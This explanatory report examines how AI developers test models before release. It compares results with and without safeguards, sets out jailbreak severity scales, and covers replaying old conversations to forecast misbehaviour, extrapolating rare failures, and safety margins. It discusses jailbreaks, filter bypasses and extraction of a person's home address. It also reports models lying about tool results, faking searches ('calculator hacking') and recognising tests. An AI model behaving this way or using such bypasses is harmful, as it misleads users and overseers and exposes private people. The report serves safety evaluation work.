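In a 2025 position paper, Dillon Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI argued that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. Scores without safeguards make a well-protected model look as dangerous as an unprotected one, while scores with safeguards can make a model look harmless when a single jailbreak would change that. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on questions about biological threats until researchers removed its refusals. Anthropic's table comes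 close to what Bowen and colleagues recommend, although the second column is for a different model. Anthropic did run one exploit-writing test with Fable 5's filters active, and the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps.

Even with the safeguards removed, testers may still miss some of what a model can do, because they have to elicit it. In the same exploit-writing test, telling Mythos 5 to keep going whenever it stopped early raised its average score only slightly, from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. Other gains have been larger. The institute found that in late 2024 the best outside software for running models as agents, which lets them use tools and work through long tasks, raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% over a basic setup. People often build such software after a model's release, too late for testers to use it beforehand. The institute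 acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

The institute repeated the warning in December 2026, after testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It had not seen models carry out original security research on their own before, and it took this as a sign that their abilities probably exceeded what it had measured.

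The same method would work for personal data. A developer could ask for 500 home addresses from the training text, once with the released model and once with a version not trained to refuse. If the released model gave none and the other gave 30, the developer would know that the safeguard was holding back at least 6% of the addresses, without having to predict any particular jailbreak. If both gave none, the released model might still have memorised some. ChatGPT withheld most of its memorised text in 2023 because it had learned to converse instead of continuing a passage, and removing its refusals alone might not have exposed that text.

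### Rating how serious a bypass is

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about severity, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to measure it. After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
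- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond what existing tools provide is rated 0 overall, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything described in the Amazon report, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would presumably be rated 0.

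The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar system for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, so assessors need results from a test without safeguards to award that score. The forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the system before then.

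Both scales measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do, so the rating can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

For private information, the change can go the other way. While the council's list of objections is online, a model that gives out Ines Varga's address adds little to a web search. If she persuades the council and the three other sites to take the pages down, the model may become the easiest place to find her address, even though its answer hasn't changed. A pre-release rating would miss this, and neither scale covers personal data.

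### Which bypasses become public

Days after the launch of Fable 5, a researcher claimed to have found a separate bypass. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Outsiders could not repeat that review because only Anthropic has the conversations.

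Anthropic keeps all conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack, and has opened a channel for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks. Both should reveal more bypasses. But attackers are unlikely to report their own, and conversations that got past the filters are the hardest for an automated review to find. The known cases are few and come mostly from researchers who wanted to publish or to help the developer, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often pre-release testing fails.

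Safeguards also change after release, even when the weights do not. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that diverts about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. A user who gets a biology answer from Fable 5 in September may face a filter that no tester saw in June. The rules on use can also change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the next version may be used to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The next version would therefore have given the Amazon researchers, without a bypass, most of what they obtained with one in June.

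## Forecasts of deployed behaviour and margins for what tests miss

Testers could in principle estimate how often a language model will give out private addresses after release, even if they never find a particular person's address or the jailbreak that releases it. Insurers do something similar when they predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Testers could later measure the error in their estimate, which they couldn't do for a general warning that someone will find a jailbreak.

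### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Researchers at OpenAI have tested forecasts of this kind on real releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe their method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an earlier model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
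2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another AI model count the replies that show each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool had returned.

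OpenAI's older method uses a fixed set of difficult prompts that made previous models misbehave. In 13 cases where both methods applied, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the older method in 7 (54%), about what chance would give. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16.

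Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2.

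Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than that simple assumption, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It did best where the rate changed a lot, and was more accurate than the assumption in 8 of 11 such cases. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

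| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low and in the wrong direction. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

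The main forecasts were also made partly after release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already public. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the forecasts were still blind.

Tests that replay real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise than written test prompts. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 said yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of the standard tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore rarely have that cue in the simulated conversations.

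### What old conversations leave out

Old conversations contain the tricks users tried, including tricks that no tester knew about. If somebody had pasted the top of the council's list of objections into an earlier model, replaying that conversation could test the new model with the same text. But the sample cannot include a technique that nobody had used when it was taken. If OpenAI had replayed ChatGPT conversations in June 2023, it would presumably have missed the divergence attack that researchers discovered that July.

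The sample also leaves out much of the traffic where extraction is likely. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API or the coding tool Codex. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone looking for a stranger's address has a reason to choose a temporary chat, and someone sending 100,000 prompts will probably automate them through the API.

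Personal data is also difficult to test for because OpenAI automatically removed identifying information from the conversations before using them. This protects users, but a question about where Ines Varga lives would presumably reach the new model without her name, so the reply would not show whether the model holds her address. None of the 20 tracked categories specifically covers personal data, memorised text or withheld facts. OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model, so a developer could add a category for private addresses, but it would need a way to keep the names in the conversations.

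The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and in a popular product such behaviour could still cause hundreds of disclosures a day. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, the simulation doesn't show what happens when a user adapts to that reply. Extracting whole books from commercial models, for example, took repeated requests to continue. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting ordinary misbehaviour, most of which doesn't depend on a persistent attacker.

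Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Given two models, the forecasts were still right 63.9% of the time about which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester with only a text interface could make such forecasts, although some categories are harder to judge without seeing the model's reasoning.

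### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A replay counts only failures that occur in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that have not yet occurred in testing. A prompt that does not produce the unwanted behaviour on one attempt may produce it on a later one, so the method measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. It then examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

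Suppose testers who know the address have an AI model write 1,000 different requests for it, then use the model's word probabilities to calculate each request's chance of producing the address. One request in 100 has a chance of at least one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and the highest chance among the 1,000 is one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). A tenfold increase in the number of requests, from 100 to 1,000, has therefore shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, the testers can continue the series to estimate the highest chance among larger numbers of requests.

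| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the best prompt produces the address |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts. If the testers sent each of their 1,000 requests once, they would almost certainly see no address. If the pattern holds and users send a million requests of the same kind, there is about a 74% chance that at least one will produce an address.

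The reason to expect such a pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other rare events. Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, and the largest values tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three other shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

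ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, the assumption implies that for large *n*

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. This is a straight line, so testers can fit it to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to values of *n* they could never afford to try. The shrinking exponent in the table is the same rule in another form.

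### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers treated 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and used them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models from before post-training.

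The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, this rose to 86%. Some of the misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. These errors matter less because most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average logarithmic error of 2.4. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. This second difference is probably more important for a safety test, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

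These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence, which testers can calculate only if they see the model's word probabilities. In a smaller experiment that used only the model's text, Jones and colleagues collected 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each prompt and counted those that contained a key word. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Black-box testers could do the same, but testing 1,000 prompts would require at least 100,000 replies, and they could hardly measure a probability as low as one in a million.

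The largest simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold for billions of prompts, but nobody has checked, and in one of their experiments the forecasts for larger deployments were more exaggerated.

### When a new technique breaks the forecast

The extrapolation assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did, only more of them. This holds for an attacker who keeps trying random variations of a request, but not for one who finds a more effective kind of request.

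In the example, suppose that one request in 100,000 quotes the top of the council's list, and that doing so produces the address one time in three. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing no such request. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests, and the line would not reveal that a much more effective kind existed. Once the trick became public, it might account for one request in a hundred. A million requests would then produce about 3,300 disclosures, compared with the forecast of about one.

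Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of prompt people send, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that the developer can revise the forecast as users' prompts change. This could catch a new trick while it is still rare or works badly, but it would be of little help to Ines Varga if the first person to use the trick was looking for her.

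Testers could instead search deliberately for the best prompt, or fine-tune the model, which usually gives a high estimate of what prompts can extract. Jones and colleagues point out that such methods may find failures too rare to come up in practice, or miss a weakness because testers searched in the wrong place.

### Margins in rules and company policies

A developer can leave a safety margin for extraction techniques that nobody has invented yet, even if it cannot forecast their effects. It can decide how much extraction would be unacceptable and release a model only if the amount extracted in testing is well below that level.

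The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers of advanced models to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that people may get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

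The code also requires testers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. When they test safeguards, they have to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Before release, the developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. A new jailbreak technique could be one such condition.

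After release, the developer has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to one already judged safe. The developer may not train on their tests without permission. With this access, the evaluators could find out whether the margin was wide enough for newer techniques.

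But the code gives no number or formula for the margin, stating only that it should be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It also concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. Developers have to consider privacy when they list other possible risks, but they may conclude that the leak of individual addresses isn't a systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter alone, but does not list Meta.

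Developers' own policies have been similarly vague. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold, which left whoever applied the policy to judge how far was sufficient. Anthropic has since rewritten it, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around published risk reports and external review. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* has gone through four versions since May 2024.

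In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Outsiders cannot check such a margin if the company has not defined the limit it is measured from.

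Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than its policy promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about their tests with the EU code's standard. The reported measures include more flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyberattack tests, and five attempts at a question instead of one. These measures make a test stronger but do not show how much stronger a later test might be.

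### How wide a margin would have to be

Measurements of earlier improvements in elicitation give some idea of how wide the margin needs to be. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study of how academic papers test AI models, collects several. Using published results on a set of programming problems, it estimates that a model keeps 53% of its performance without a scaffold (the software that lets it work through a task as an agent), 69% without tools, and 90% without step-by-step reasoning. Adding the missing aid would therefore multiply performance by about 1.9, 1.4 and 1.1 respectively.

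These figures probably overstate the gains, because each comparison also changes the model. The scaffold figure, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles they checked on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, so better data would be hard to collect from the literature.

Programming is also a skill, so the earlier experiments on stored information are more relevant here. They used the same model but changed the technique or the way of counting.

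| Model | What changed | What increased | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repeating "Let me think." before the answer | Correct answers to one set of factual questions | 1.3 times |
| OLMo 2 32B | Counting nearly exact copies as well as exact ones | Wikipedia passages that users could plausibly extract | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Putting unrelated questions and answers in the prompt | Facts stated about censored topics | 3.5 times |
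| ChatGPT in 2023 | The divergence attack | Copied passages in the output | 150 times |

These are some of the more striking results, and most new techniques presumably achieve very little. But a developer has to plan for the successful ones if it wants to be safe against the next one.

Suppose a developer will not release a model from which users could extract more than 10% of the home addresses in its training text. Its testers try 500 addresses and recover 30, or 6%. This leaves a margin for a technique that recovers about 1.7 times as many, which covers the first gain in the table but not the second. To allow for a 3.5-fold gain, the testers would have to recover no more than 14 of the 500. To allow for a 150-fold gain, the true recovery rate in testing would have to be below 0.07%, and to show that, the testers would have to try about 4,500 addresses and recover none. Few developers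 would accept a margin that wide for every kind of information, and for most kinds it would be far wider than necessary.

Multiplying the test result by a fixed number also fails when the result is zero, as it was for gpt-oss on biological threats until fine-tuning removed its refusals. The margin should therefore depend on why the tests found so little. If the model was only refusing, the developer can start from the result without refusals, and the margin need only cover what better techniques would add. The EU code supports this by requiring developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from a fully elicited model.

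A developer could also set its margin based on how accurate its own past assessments were, as the code implies when it mentions that accuracy. OpenAI has now started to build such a record for ordinary misbehaviour, but its published forecasts don't cover private addresses.
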